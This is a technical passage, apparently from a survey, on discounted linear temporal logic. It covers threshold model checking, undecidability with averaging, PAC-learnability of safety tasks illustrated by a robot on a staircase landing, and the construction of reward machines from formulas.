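Conjunctions have a similar problem because each part has its own windows, which close independently. If p first becomes true at step 5, F_μ p has probability 0.590, but F_μ p ∧ F_μ p has probability 0.590² = 0.349, so stating a requirement twice makes it less likely to be satisfied. In discounted LTL, conjunction takes the minimum of its parts' values, so repeating a requirement has no effect.

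### Checking a system against a threshold

Almagor and colleagues wanted to verify systems rather than train agents. They model a system as a Kripke structure, a finite graph with labeled states, where a state may have several successors but transitions have no probabilities. The system's value is the lowest value (strictly, the infimum) of any of its paths. The threshold problem is to decide whether this value is at least v.

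The standard method for checking a system against an ordinary LTL formula translates the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that accepts an infinite trace if some run on it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The method then searches for a counterexample, which is a path of the system that the automaton accepts. Discounted formulas have infinitely many possible values, so an automaton that tracked the exact value would need infinitely many states. Weighted automata can compute with such values, but many questions about these automata are undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly in every case.

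The algorithm of Almagor and colleagues avoids computing the value. The states of its automaton are assertions of the form "ψ > t" or "ψ < t", where ψ is a part of the formula and t is a number. To test whether φ exceeds v, the automaton starts in the state "φ > v". At each step it replaces its current assertion by simpler ones. For exponential discounting, the main rules are these:

| Assertion | What it requires |
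|---|---|
| p > t, with t < 1 | p is true now |
| ¬ψ > t | ψ < 1 − t |
| φ ∨ ψ > t | φ > t or ψ > t |
| X ψ > t | ψ > t at the next step |
| φ U_λ ψ > t, with 0 < t < 1 | ψ > t now, or else φ > t now and φ U_λ ψ > t/λ at the next step |
| φ U_λ ψ > t, with t ≥ 1 | impossible |
| φ U_λ ψ > 0 | an ordinary "until", without a deadline |

Assertions with "<" have mirror-image rules. The division by λ is what makes the automaton finite. Because the next step counts for less, the formula has to reach a higher value there to make up for it. For F_0.9 p > 0.5, the thresholds at successive steps are

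0.5, 0.556, 0.617, 0.686, 0.762, 0.847, 0.941

The next threshold would be 1.045, which no formula's value can exceed, so the automaton needs seven assertions for this formula. It rejects any trace on which p has not occurred by step 6. This cut-off is correct because 0.9⁶ = 0.531 and 0.9⁷ = 0.478.

The negation rule turns G_0.9 p > 0.5 into F_0.9 ¬p < 0.5. The thresholds rise in the same way, but with the opposite result, since the assertion is certain to hold once the threshold exceeds 1. The automaton therefore requires p at steps 0 to 6 and accepts whatever happens afterwards.

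In a nested formula, the outer operator passes its current threshold to the inner one. For example, in F_0.9 G_0.9 p > 0.5, if p holds from step 0, G_0.9 p has to exceed 0.5, so p has to hold for seven steps. If p holds from step 2, the threshold is 0.617 and p has to hold for ten steps. If p holds from step 6, the threshold is 0.941 and p has to hold for 27 steps. The earlier trace on which p is true from step 2 to step 11 just satisfies the formula, with a value of 0.528.

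The same reasoning shows that the number of assertions is finite for every formula and every discount function. Since η tends to 0, any positive threshold rises above 1 after finitely many steps. Each discounted operator therefore passes on only finitely many thresholds, and a formula has finitely many operators. A threshold of 0 is the exception, because F_η p > 0 is true however late p comes, so no fixed number of steps is enough to decide it. In this case the algorithm drops the discount and uses an ordinary LTL formula of similar length.

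The automaton built so far is alternating, which means it can choose which assertion to follow when a rule contains "or", but must follow several at once when a rule contains "and". The next stage turns it into an ordinary Büchi automaton, in which each state is a set of assertions that must all hold. In general this increases the size exponentially, because n assertions have 2ⁿ subsets. Here the resulting automaton is only polynomially larger than the alternating one, because most subsets are redundant. For example, a state that contains both "ψ < 0.3" and "ψ < 0.5" can drop the second, which follows from the first.

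To decide whether the system's value is at least v, the algorithm builds the automaton for ¬φ > 1 − v and searches for a path of the system that the automaton accepts. If one exists, the automaton also accepts a lasso, which is a path that leads into a cycle and repeats it forever. This lasso is a counterexample because its value is below v. If the search finds no accepted lasso, the system meets the threshold.

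With exponential discounting, checking a system takes memory polynomial in the length of the formula and the threshold (PSPACE). For a fixed formula, a nondeterministic algorithm needs memory only logarithmic in the number of system states (NLOGSPACE). Both bounds are the same as for ordinary LTL. In logics with undiscounted running totals, the dependence on the size of the system is doubly exponential where the problem is decidable at all.

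The automaton becomes large when λ is close to 1, which is not obvious from the bounds. A single F_λ p > v needs about log v / log λ assertions, which is the half-life of the discount when v = 0.5. That is 7 at λ = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999, so each further 9 adds one digit to the formula but makes the automaton about ten times as large. Other discount curves can be worse at low thresholds. With v = 0.001, the curve 1/(i + 1) requires 999 steps, compared with 66 for 0.9ⁱ.

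Running the algorithm repeatedly with different thresholds can narrow down the value to any desired precision. If the first test uses v = ½ and each test halves the interval, seven tests locate the value to within 0.01. In the journal version, Almagor and colleagues report that a method for computing the exact value "remains elusive".

### A set of traces that no automaton recognises

The formula G F_η p, with an ordinary "always" and a discounted "eventually", shows why the algorithm relies on lassos. Its value depends on the longest wait for the next p. If the gaps between one p and the next are 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps long, every wait ends, but the waits grow without limit and the value is 0. The value is positive exactly when the gap lengths are bounded.

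Almagor and colleagues note that the traces on which G F_η p is positive do not form an omega-regular set, so no finite automaton recognises them. On a lasso, the gaps between occurrences of p repeat, so they are bounded whenever p occurs infinitely often. The set therefore contains the same lassos as the set defined by the LTL formula GF p. Two omega-regular sets that contain the same lassos are equal, because their difference is also omega-regular and any nonempty omega-regular set contains a lasso. But the trace with ever longer gaps satisfies GF p and gives G F_η p the value 0, so the two sets differ and the first cannot be omega-regular.

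The example depends on G being undiscounted. If G also has a discount below 1, gaps matter less the later they occur, and the formula has a positive value whenever p occurs at least once.

The automaton for φ > v may therefore accept traces that never settle into a cycle and whose value is exactly v. This doesn't affect checking a finite system, because only lassos matter there, but it does affect synthesis, where the algorithm constructs the system. The designer divides the propositions into inputs, which the environment controls, and outputs. The algorithm then looks for a transducer, a finite-state program that reads the inputs and chooses the outputs. The environment may send a sequence of inputs that never settles into a cycle.

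For this reason, the synthesis guarantee has a gap. If some transducer keeps the value *above* v on every input sequence, the algorithm finds one that keeps it *at least* at v. If the best transducer only reaches v, the algorithm may not find it. For instance, if the earliest possible grant is at step 1, the formula F_0.5 *grant* can never be worth more than 0.5, so the algorithm offers no guarantee for v = 0.5. A designer can work around this by asking for slightly less, such as v = 0.49, for which the algorithm finds a transducer that guarantees a value of at least 0.49.

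### Averaging makes checking undecidable

The averaging operator ⊕ gives φ ⊕ ψ the value (x + y)/2 when φ has the value x and ψ the value y. With ⊕ added, model checking stays in PSPACE for LTL without discounting and stays polynomial for discounted CTL. But Almagor and colleagues proved that adding ⊕ to their discounted logic makes it undecidable whether a formula is valid, meaning that its value is above v on every possible trace.

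The proof uses two-counter machines. These are programs with two counters, x and y, that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, jump to another line, test whether a counter is zero, and halt. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts. The same is true of deciding whether it halts with both counters at zero, because any program can clear its counters before halting.

A trace can record a run of such a program. Each stage of the run is written as the current line number, followed by one x for each unit in the first counter, one y for each unit in the second, and a separator #. Line 4 with both counters at 1 becomes 4xy#. One of the paper's examples is a seven-line program that adds 1 to x, moves this unit over to y, removes it and halts. Its run is the trace

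1#2x#3x#4xy#5y#2y#6y#7#

followed by separators forever. Ordinary LTL formulas can check that the run starts correctly, that each line leads to the right next line and that the program halts with empty counters. They cannot check that the counters are right from one stage to the next, because this means comparing two numbers of any size.

Discounting and averaging together make the comparison possible. Suppose a trace begins with i copies of a, followed by j copies of b. The formula A = a U_η ¬a has the value η(i), so it encodes the first number. Similarly, B = a U (b U_η ¬b) has the value η(j). The formula

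(A ⊕ ¬B) ∧ (¬A ⊕ B)

then has the value

½ − |η(i) − η(j)| / 2

This equals ½ if i = j and is lower otherwise, because η never takes the same value twice. With η(i) = 0.9ⁱ, the value is 0.464 for i = 3 and j = 4, and 0.4997 for i = 50 and j = 51. A test with the exact threshold ½ can therefore detect an error of 1 in a counter of any size.

Almagor and colleagues combine these checks, one for each command of the program, into a formula φ. The program halts with empty counters if and only if some trace gives φ a value of at least ½. On such a trace ¬φ has a value of at most ½, so the program fails to halt with empty counters exactly when ¬φ is above ½ on every trace. An algorithm for validity would therefore solve the halting problem. Model checking is also undecidable, and both results need only a single discount function.

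The threshold algorithm fails here because "φ ⊕ ψ > t" does not reduce to finitely many simpler assertions. A high value of φ can compensate for a low value of ψ in infinitely many proportions. The proof also needs the undiscounted G to make a counting error matter as much late in the run as at the start, so it does not apply directly to the strictly discounted logic of Alur and colleagues.

### Near-optimal paths and several agents

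Undecidability depends on exact thresholds. Nakagawa and Hasuo instead look for the best path through a Kripke structure and accept any path whose value is within a margin ε of the best. This makes the problem decidable even with averaging. At a margin of 0.01, for example, the algorithm does not have to distinguish a counter of 50 from a counter of 51. The margin also creates what they call an event horizon, a time after which nothing can change the value by more than ε.

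Some margin is necessary because a best path may not exist. In their example, the system can visit p at most once, and the formula is G_η F p, with a discounted "always" and an ordinary "eventually". A visit at step n keeps F p true up to that step and gives the value 1 − η(n + 1). With η(i) = 0.9ⁱ, this is 0.651 for a visit at step 9 and more than 0.9999 for a visit at step 99. A later visit always gives a higher value, but never visiting p gives 0.

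Without averaging, the problem is in PSPACE in the size of the formula, and repeated threshold tests also solve it. With averaging, the bound rises to exponential memory. In Nakagawa and Hasuo's experiments, the final automaton for the averaging formula F_0.5 p ⊕ F_0.5 q had 128 states at a margin of 0.1 and 7,421 at 0.01. With discount factors of 0.6, it had 477 states at a margin of 0.1, and the program did not finish within two minutes at 0.01. A factor of 0.6 corresponds to a half-life of less than two steps, so averaging is far from practical for long tasks.

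*Discounting in Strategy Logic* (Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel, 2023) extends the discounted operators to several agents, each of which can have its own discount function. Strategy logic can express that an agent has a strategy that works whatever the others do, or that no agent gains by changing strategy alone. In one example, Ann and Bob interview three candidates in turn and hire the first one they both approve. Hiring anyone at step i is worth (½)ⁱ to Bob and 1/(i + 1) to Ann, except that the second candidate is worth 1 to Ann at any time, which her goal expresses with an ordinary "eventually". If both approve everyone, they hire the first candidate and each scores 0.5. If Ann rejects the first candidate, they hire the second, and she scores 1 while Bob scores 0.25. Neither can then do better by changing strategy alone.

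For agents that choose actions based only on the current state, checking such formulas is PSPACE-complete, provided the discount functions can be computed in polynomial space. For agents that remember the whole history, checking formulas with exponential discounting is no harder than checking ordinary strategy logic, which already takes a great deal of computation.

All these extensions of Almagor and colleagues' logic assume a known system without probabilities. Littman and colleagues wrote that algorithms for discounted LTL on probabilistic systems did not yet exist, and Nakagawa and Hasuo listed Markov decision processes as future work.

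## Why discounting makes a task learnable from samples

The algorithms described so far take the system's behaviour as input, but a learning agent does not know its environment's transition probabilities and has only a finite number of steps to learn from. Under plain LTL, learning a task this way can be impossible, because a danger too rare to appear in the agent's experience can still make a policy certain to fail. Discounting helps because it gives the distant future little weight.

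### A danger too rare to find

Alur and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with a three-state environment. In a version adapted to the cleaning robot, the robot is on a landing between two staircases. At each step it keeps to the left (a₁) or to the right (a₂). One side is safe, but on the other the robot falls with probability δ per step and then stays at the bottom of the stairs forever. The right side is dangerous in building A, and the left side is dangerous in building B. The robot does not know which building it is in, and its task is G ¬*stairs*.

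In building A, a robot that always keeps left satisfies the formula with probability 1. A robot that always keeps right survives n steps with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so it is certain to fall eventually, however small δ is. Until it falls, the robot sees only the landing, so its policy amounts to a sequence of lefts and rights, possibly a random one. Any infinite sequence contains infinitely many lefts or infinitely many rights, so a robot that follows it is certain to fall in at least one of the buildings. A policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings therefore add up to at most 1. If near-optimal means within ε of the optimum, for some ε < ½, no policy is near-optimal in both buildings.

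The robot therefore has to find out which building it is in, and only a fall can tell it. Suppose it can practise for N steps, starting again from the landing after each fall, and must then choose a policy. With δ = 0.000001 and N = 10,000, it has at least a 99% chance of never falling. Its experience is then the same in both buildings, and whatever rule it uses to choose a policy, the choice is wrong at least half the time in one of them. To keep the chance of a wrong choice down to α in both buildings, it needs

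N ≥ log(2α) / log(1 − δ)

Yang and colleagues (2021) derived this bound for a similar pair of environments. For α = 0.1, the bound is 161 steps at δ = 0.01, 1,609 at δ = 0.001 and 1.6 million at δ = 0.000001. No number of steps fixed in advance is enough for every δ.

The PAC-MDP standard is slightly more lenient because the agent does not have to know when it has finished learning, as long as it has a bad policy in at most N rounds. Alur and colleagues (2021) proved that no algorithm meets even this standard for safety tasks such as G ¬*stairs*. Their proof uses a slightly different environment but also works for the landing. Suppose an algorithm meets the standard with a 10% chance of failure. Let it run for 2N + 1 rounds, and choose δ so small that it has at least a 90% chance of seeing no fall in those rounds. Then in either building, A or B, there is at least an 80% chance that the algorithm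 sees no fall and that most of its policies are near-optimal for that building.

Suppose the algorithm runs in a third building, where both sides are safe. Its experience there is the same as in A or B without a fall, so there is at least an 80% chance that most of its policies are near-optimal for A, and at least an 80% chance that most are near-optimal for B. No policy is near-optimal for both, so these two outcomes exclude each other. But their probabilities add up to at least 160%, which is impossible, so the algorithm cannot exist.

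Even an almost perfect model of the environment may be useless for choosing a policy. Suppose that a landing is completely safe, and that the robot could also try to leap across the stairwell to a safe room but would always fall. Its model wrongly includes a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step on the landing and a one-in-a-million chance that the leap succeeds. In this model, a robot that stays on the landing is certain to fall eventually, so the leap is the better choice. Alur and colleagues (2021) prove that, however small the model's errors are, the best policy for the model can have a satisfaction probability of 0 in the real environment.

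### Which LTL formulas are learnable

The problem affects almost all of LTL. Yang and colleagues (2021) proved that an LTL formula is PAC-MDP learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some number H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. The formula *up* ∧ X *up* is finitary with H = 2. F *charger* is not, because a robot that has not yet reached the charger may still do so, and G ¬*stairs* is not, because a robot that has not yet fallen may still fall. Of the six formulas in the table that introduced LTL, only X *stairs* is finitary. Whether a formula is finitary depends on its meaning rather than its wording. For example, F *charger* ∨ G ¬*charger* is finitary because every trace satisfies it.

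To prove that other formulas are not learnable, Yang and colleagues build a version of the two buildings for each of them. Each version uses a loop of labels that can repeat any finite number of times without settling whether the formula is satisfied. For G ¬*stairs*, the loop is a step on the landing. Repeating it forever satisfies the formula, but a later fall would violate it. For F *charger*, the loop is a step spent away from the charger. Repeating it forever violates the formula, but the robot can still satisfy it by reaching the charger later.

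Every formula that is not finitary has a loop of at least one of these kinds. To see why, we can translate the formula into a deterministic automaton that accepts or rejects a trace according to the states it visits infinitely often. If no accepting cycle had a path to a rejecting cycle, the formula would be settled as true as soon as the automaton entered an accepting cycle, so finitely many steps would confirm every success. Similarly, if no rejecting cycle had a path to an accepting cycle, finitely many steps would confirm every failure. A formula with both properties is finitary, so any other formula must have a cycle from which the outcome can still change.

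In both environments, the agent goes round this loop. In the first, one action at the end of each round leads with probability p to a region where the formula is true, and the other leads with the same probability to a region where it is false. Otherwise the agent goes round again. The second environment swaps the two actions. Every run eventually leaves the loop, so a policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. The agent cannot tell the environments apart until it has left the loop at least once, and the number of samples it needs grows without limit as p tends to 0. This is true even if the agent can try any action in any state directly.

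The other direction of the theorem is easier. If the first H steps determine whether the formula holds, the agent can treat the task as one that ends after H steps and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. PAC algorithms for such tasks already existed.

Yang and colleagues also ran published algorithms for learning LTL tasks. In one test, the task was to reach a state h (written F h) in an environment with two actions, one leading to h with probability p and the other to a dead end with probability p. They varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and estimated how often each algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best. For every p, success became nearly certain with enough samples, but the number needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell, so a user who does not know p cannot tell when to stop sampling.

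An algorithm can avoid the theorem by using prior information about the environment, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability. It can also report how far its policy may be from the best, although in the worst case this margin is 1, which is uninformative. The remaining option is to change what the formula means.

### How far ahead a discounted formula reaches

Under strict discounting, a long enough prefix of a trace approximately determines the value of any formula. If two traces agree on their first T steps, their satisfaction values differ by at most λᵀ, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. Only simple formulas such as X p are finitary, meaning that a prefix of fixed length determines their value exactly.

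Under the scoring rules, a formula's values on two traces that share their first T steps differ by at most λᵀ. A proposition has the same value on both traces if they agree on the current step. The operator X evaluates its subformula one step ahead, where the traces share one fewer step, and multiplies the difference there by λ. "Until" evaluates a subformula i steps ahead, where the traces share T − i steps, so its values differ by at most λᵀ⁻ⁱ. Multiplying by λⁱ reduces this difference to at most λᵀ. Beyond step T, the terms are no larger than λᵀ, so they cannot differ by more. Negation, minimum and maximum never increase a difference.

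To know the value to within ε, it is therefore enough to look

T = log ε / log λ

steps ahead, rounded up. For ε = 0.01 this gives 44 steps at λ = 0.9 and 459 steps at λ = 0.99. In terms of the half-life the number is always the same: an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 6.6 half-lives. The length of the formula makes no difference. The bound cannot be improved in general, since F p has the value λᵀ if p first becomes true at step T and 0 if it never does.

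A single undiscounted operator can break this property. For example, in G F_0.9 p, where G has no discount, a trace on which p is always true has value 1, while a trace on which p is true for a million steps and then never again has value 0. The logic of Almagor and colleagues allows such formulas and includes all of plain LTL, so the impossibility result applies to it. This is a good reason for Alur and colleagues (2023) to require strict discounting.

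Discounting also corrects the decision about the leap. With λ = 0.99, the value of G ¬*stairs* under the slightly wrong model is 0.9999 if the robot stays on the landing and about 0.01 if it leaps, so the robot stays.

### The learning algorithm

Alur and colleagues use the bound to prove that a PAC-MDP algorithm exists for every strictly discounted formula, even if its operators have different discount factors. The algorithm first calculates T from ε and the largest discount factor. It then unrolls the environment for T steps, replacing each state with many copies, one for each sequence of labels the agent could have seen on the way there.

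The copies record the labels seen so far, which a formula such as ¬*stairs* U *charger* depends on. If the robot reaches the charger at step 2, the route over the stairs ends in the state "charger, after ∅ and {*stairs*}" and the route through the corridor ends in "charger, after ∅ and ∅", so the two routes can earn different rewards. The agent can practise in the unrolled MDP without knowing any probabilities, by acting in the real environment and recording the labels.

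The agent receives no reward until step T, when it receives the value of the formula on the labels it has recorded, with every subformula counted as 0 beyond the end of the record. An existing PAC algorithm for a fixed number of steps can then find a policy within ε of the best for these rewards. In the original environment, the agent follows this policy for T steps, and what it does afterwards has little effect on the formula's value.

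The learned policy may fall short by ε in the unrolled MDP, and cutting the trace off at T can misstate the values of the learned policy and the best policy by up to ε each, for a total error of up to 3ε. Alur and colleagues state 2ε, which is correct if the final reward is the lowest value that any continuation of the record could have. The difference does not affect the theorem, because the algorithm can set ε to a third of the error the user will accept.

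The theorem does not guarantee fast learning. One proposition gives two possible labels at each step, so the record can take 2⁴⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹³) forms at λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, and about 10¹³⁸ at λ = 0.99 with the same ε. The definition of PAC-MDP that Alur and colleagues use requires only that some bound exists. In their 2021 paper, they call an algorithm efficient only if the bound is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and in the inverses of the two tolerances.

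For a fixed formula with one proposition, the number of records is polynomial in 1/ε, but the exponent is the half-life. Halving ε adds one half-life to the horizon, which multiplies the number of records by about 96 at λ = 0.9 and by about 10²¹ at λ = 0.99. The bound must also depend on λ, because as λ approaches 1 the horizon grows without limit and the difficulties of plain LTL return.

These numbers are upper limits, and many tasks are easier. On the landing, the robot can produce only 45 different records in the 44 steps after the start, because it either falls at one of those steps or does not fall. The construction also treats copies of a state as unrelated, although the probability of slipping in the corridor does not depend on the labels seen before. An agent that pooled its experience across copies would need fewer samples, but it might still have to work out an action for each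 record. When all operators share one discount factor, a reward machine is more practical because it can replace the record with a finite summary.

### The price of ignoring rare dangers

On the landing, the discounted version of G ¬*stairs* is worth 1 − λⁿ if the robot falls at step n. If it always keeps to the dangerous side, it first finds itself on the stairs at step n with probability δ(1 − δ)ⁿ⁻¹, so its expected value is

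1 − δλ / (1 − λ(1 − δ))

With λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, the dangerous side is worth 0.990 and the safe side is worth 1. A robot on the dangerous side is certain to fall eventually, after 10,000 steps on average. At ten steps per second, that is about 17 minutes, but the half-life of the discount is only seven seconds.

The best policy still keeps to the safe side, but even the worst policy on the landing comes within 0.01 of the best value. An algorithm can therefore satisfy the PAC-MDP standard at that tolerance and still output a policy that is certain to fail in the undiscounted sense. If the formula also rewards speed, even an optimal policy may accept the danger to save a little time.

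A larger λ makes the agent more careful but lengthens the horizon. The values below are for ε = 0.01, and the last column gives the largest δ at which the dangerous side still counts as near-optimal.

| λ | Horizon T | Value of the dangerous side at δ = 0.0001 | Largest δ the agent may ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 0.999 | 0.0011 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 0.990 | 0.00010 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 0.909 | 0.000010 |
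| 0.9999 | 46,050 | 0.500 | 0.0000010 |

As a rule of thumb, the agent may ignore a danger on the landing if its probability per step is below ε(1 − λ). The agent can learn from a limited number of samples because discounting keeps the dangers that would take longest to find from changing the result by more than ε. A designer who cares about a one-in-a-million danger can set λ = 0.9999, but the horizon is then a thousand times as long as at λ = 0.9.

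No other objective avoids this trade-off entirely. If δ is small enough, an agent with a fixed number of samples will almost always have the same experience in both buildings. For an objective to be learnable, some policy must therefore be near-optimal under it in both. In at least one of the buildings, that policy eventually falls with probability at least ½.

### Continuity as the general condition

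The argument for discounted LTL uses only the fact that the distant future has little effect on the formula's value. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) turns this fact into a general condition on objectives that assign a bounded score to each run. Such an objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The paper proves that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, meaning that a number of samples independent of the transition probabilities is enough to find a near-optimal policy with high probability.

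Their proof also unrolls the environment, but it records states and actions instead of labels. It scores a run that stops at H by continuing the run in an arbitrary fixed way and scoring the result. For strictly discounted LTL, H is the horizon T calculated above. Scores in plain LTL are always 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 are equal. A plain LTL formula is therefore uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary.

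This first result assumes that the agent can look up the exact score of any infinite run. An actual algorithm has to calculate scores and find H itself. Yang and colleagues show that it can do both if the objective is computable, meaning that some program can read the run step by step and output its score to any requested accuracy. To find H, the algorithm tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, running the program on every possible sequence of each length. If the program tries to read past the end of any sequence, that length is too small. The search always ends because every computable objective is uniformly continuous.

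The condition covers reward machines with discounted rewards and the geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues, where each operator has a window that closes at random. Once all of a formula's windows close at the same step, the rest of the trace no longer matters. If each of k windows closes with probability μ per step, the chance that this has not happened within H steps is (1 − μᵏ)ᴴ. The grid task with red, blue and green cells has three windows. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this bound gives a horizon of 4,603 steps, compared with 44 for the same formula in discounted LTL at λ = 0.9. The geometric formula's true horizon may well be shorter, but this proof does not establish that.

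Continuity is sufficient for learning but not necessary. For example, one objective gives a score of 0 to the trace *abaabaaab*…, in which each block of *a* is one longer than the last, and 1 to every other trace. It is not continuous, because a trace can follow this pattern for arbitrarily long and then depart from it. But it is still easy to learn. A finite environment and a policy without memory form a finite-state Markov chain, which produces this trace with probability 0, so every such policy scores 1 and is optimal. Yang and colleagues knew of no similar objective in the literature, and they conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, of the learnable objectives that researchers had proposed.

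## Turning a formula into rewards

The central theorem of Alur and colleagues provides the reward machine that replaces the learning algorithm's record of labels. If all the temporal operators in a formula φ have the same discount factor λ, then there is a reward machine, also with discount factor λ, whose discounted sum of rewards equals the satisfaction value of φ on every trace. The proof builds this machine from the formula one operator at a time, so it is also an algorithm.

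### Why equality on every trace matters

A policy and an environment together determine the probability of each trace. If each trace gets the same value from the machine as from the formula, the average values are also the same, whatever the probabilities are. Every policy's expected reward therefore equals its expected satisfaction value, in every MDP and with every labelling of its states. A policy within 0.01 of the best expected reward is also within 0.01 of the best expected satisfaction value.

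This is stronger than a correct reduction, which only has to preserve optimal policies. Unlike the hand-written penalty, the machine does not depend on the chance of slipping. A designer can therefore translate ¬*stairs* U *charger* once and use the machine in every building, with any learning algorithm for discounted rewards.

### Propositions, "not" and "next"

The machines pay in instalments. Since a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − λ), a machine can award the value 1 by paying 1 − λ at every step, and the value 0 by paying nothing. At λ = 0.9 the instalment is 0.1. The three simplest constructions follow from this:

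| Formula | Machine |
|---|---|
| p | Reads the first label. Pays 1 − λ at every step if p is true there, and 0 at every step if not. |
| ¬φ | Has the same states and transitions as the machine for φ, but pays (1 − λ) − c wherever that machine pays c. |
| X φ | Pays 0 for one step, then runs the machine for φ. |

Replacing c by (1 − λ) − c at every step changes the total to 1 minus the old total, as negation requires. Waiting one step multiplies every later reward by λ, which matches the rule for X. The construction assumes λ > 0 because it later divides by λ. If λ = 0, the first label determines the value and the machine is trivial.

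All three constructions preserve the following properties, which Alur and colleagues call invariants:

1. On every trace, the discounted sum of the rewards equals the value of the formula.
2. Within each strongly connected component of the machine, every transition pays the same reward, which is either 0 or 1 − λ. A strongly connected component is a group of states that the machine can travel between in both directions, so once it leaves a component it never returns.
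3. Every reward lies between 0 and 1 − λ.

The third invariant guarantees that the rewards from step n onwards add up to at least 0 and at most λⁿ. The second invariant makes the machine for "or" finite.

### "Or" and the scaled difference

The value of φ₁ ∨ φ₂ is the larger of the values of φ₁ and φ₂, each of which is now a discounted sum of rewards. Giving the larger of the two rewards at each step can make the total too high. An example is F *a* ∨ G *b* with λ = 0.9, on a trace where *b* first fails at step 3 and *a* first holds at step 4. The machine for G *b* gives a reward of 0.1 at each of steps 0 to 2 and none afterwards, for a discounted total of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The machine for F *a* gives 0.1 at each step from step 4 onwards, for a discounted total of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. The value of the disjunction is therefore 0.656, but giving the larger reward at each step produces a discounted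 total of 0.927.

The new machine instead keeps its running total equal to the larger of the two running totals. To do this it runs both machines side by side and stores how far apart they are. The plain difference between the totals would not be a useful number to store, since a gap of 0.1 is small at step 0 and decisive at step 50, when all the remaining rewards together are worth only 0.005. The machine therefore stores the scaled difference

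ζ = (total of machine 1 − total of machine 2) / λⁿ

where n is the number of steps taken. This expresses the gap in units of the next reward, and the machine does not have to know n. It starts in the state (q₁, q₂, ζ) with both machines in their initial states and ζ = 0.

Suppose that the two machines would pay r₁ and r₂ on the current label. The scaled difference, still in the units of the current step, becomes

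f = r₁ − r₂ + ζ

and the combined machine pays

- r₁ + min{0, ζ} if f ≥ 0
- r₂ − max{0, ζ} if f < 0.

If the same machine stays ahead, the output is its full reward. If the other machine takes the lead, the output is the new leader's reward minus the gap it had to close. This output can't be negative. For instance, if machine 1 takes the lead, ζ was negative and the output r₁ + ζ equals f + r₂, which is at least 0.

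The next state depends on ζ:

- If ζ lies strictly between −1 and 1, both machines advance and ζ becomes f/λ.
- If ζ ≥ 1, only machine 1 continues.
- If ζ ≤ −1, only machine 2 continues.

The threshold is 1 because a machine can gain at most λⁿ from step n onwards, which is 1 in scaled units. A machine that is behind by 1 scaled unit can therefore at best tie.

The table below shows the run for F *a* ∨ G *b* on the trace above, with F *a* as machine 1. The ζ column shows the value of ζ before each step.

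| Step | F *a* pays | G *b* pays | ζ | f | Combined machine pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.100 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.111 | −0.211 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.235 | −0.335 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.372 | −0.372 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.413 | −0.313 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.348 | −0.248 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.275 | −0.175 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.195 | −0.095 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.105 | −0.005 | 0 |
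| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.006 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.204 | 0.1 |

The machine gives a reward of 0.1 at every step from step 10 on. Before step 16, ζ reaches 1.08 and the machine for G *b* drops out. The first three rewards contribute 0.271 to the discounted return, the reward at step 9 contributes 0.9⁹ × 0.094 = 0.036, and those from step 10 on contribute 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, for a total of 0.656.

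The comparison ends sooner on other traces. If *b* holds for the first seven steps and *a* does not occur, ζ falls to −1.09 and only the machine for G *b* continues, because G *b* is by then worth at least 0.522 and an *a* at step 7 would be worth only 0.478. If *b* instead fails at step 3, as above, an *a* can still raise the total as late as step 12.

The constructions for "not" and "or" also cover "and", because φ₁ ∧ φ₂ stands for ¬(¬φ₁ ∨ ¬φ₂). The resulting machine's total always equals the smaller of the running totals for φ₁ and φ₂.

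### Why the machine is finite

Since ζ is a real number, the combined machine could have infinitely many states. Alur and colleagues rule this out with the second invariant. As long as each of the two machines stays within one component, its reward is constant, so there are only three cases:

- Both machines pay the same. Then ζ becomes ζ/λ at each step. It stays at 0 if it is 0, and otherwise moves away from 0 until it leaves the interval from −1 to 1.
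- Machine 1 pays 1 − λ and machine 2 pays 0. Then ζ becomes (ζ + 1 − λ)/λ, which means that its distance from −1 is divided by λ at each step. It rises until it passes 1.
- Machine 1 pays 0 and machine 2 pays 1 − λ. Then the distance from 1 grows in the same way, and ζ falls until it passes −1.

In the example, ζ is −0.413 when *a* arrives at step 4, so its distance from −1 is 0.587. This distance has to grow to 2, which takes twelve steps, so the comparison ends before step 16.

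So from any starting value, ζ takes only finitely many values before one of the machines drops out or moves to a new component. There are finitely many pairs of components, and the machines can't return to a pair they have left. The first pair starts from ζ = 0, so it produces finitely many values. Each later pair starts from the finitely many values that earlier pairs pass on, so it also produces finitely many. Alur and colleagues draw the machine for p ∨ X q at λ = ⅔, where ζ takes seven values: −5⁄4, −½, 0, ½, ¾, 9⁄8 and 5⁄4.

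The new machine must also satisfy the invariants so that the construction can continue to the next operator. The first invariant holds because the new machine's running total equals the larger of the two original totals after every step, and therefore also in the limit. The third follows from the reward rule. To check the second, we consider a cycle of the new machine. If only one of the original machines is still running, the cycle belongs to that machine and gives a constant reward. If both are running, ζ must return to its starting value, which is possible only if ζ is 0 and both machines give the same reward. The reward on the cycle is then 0 throughout or 1 − λ throughout.

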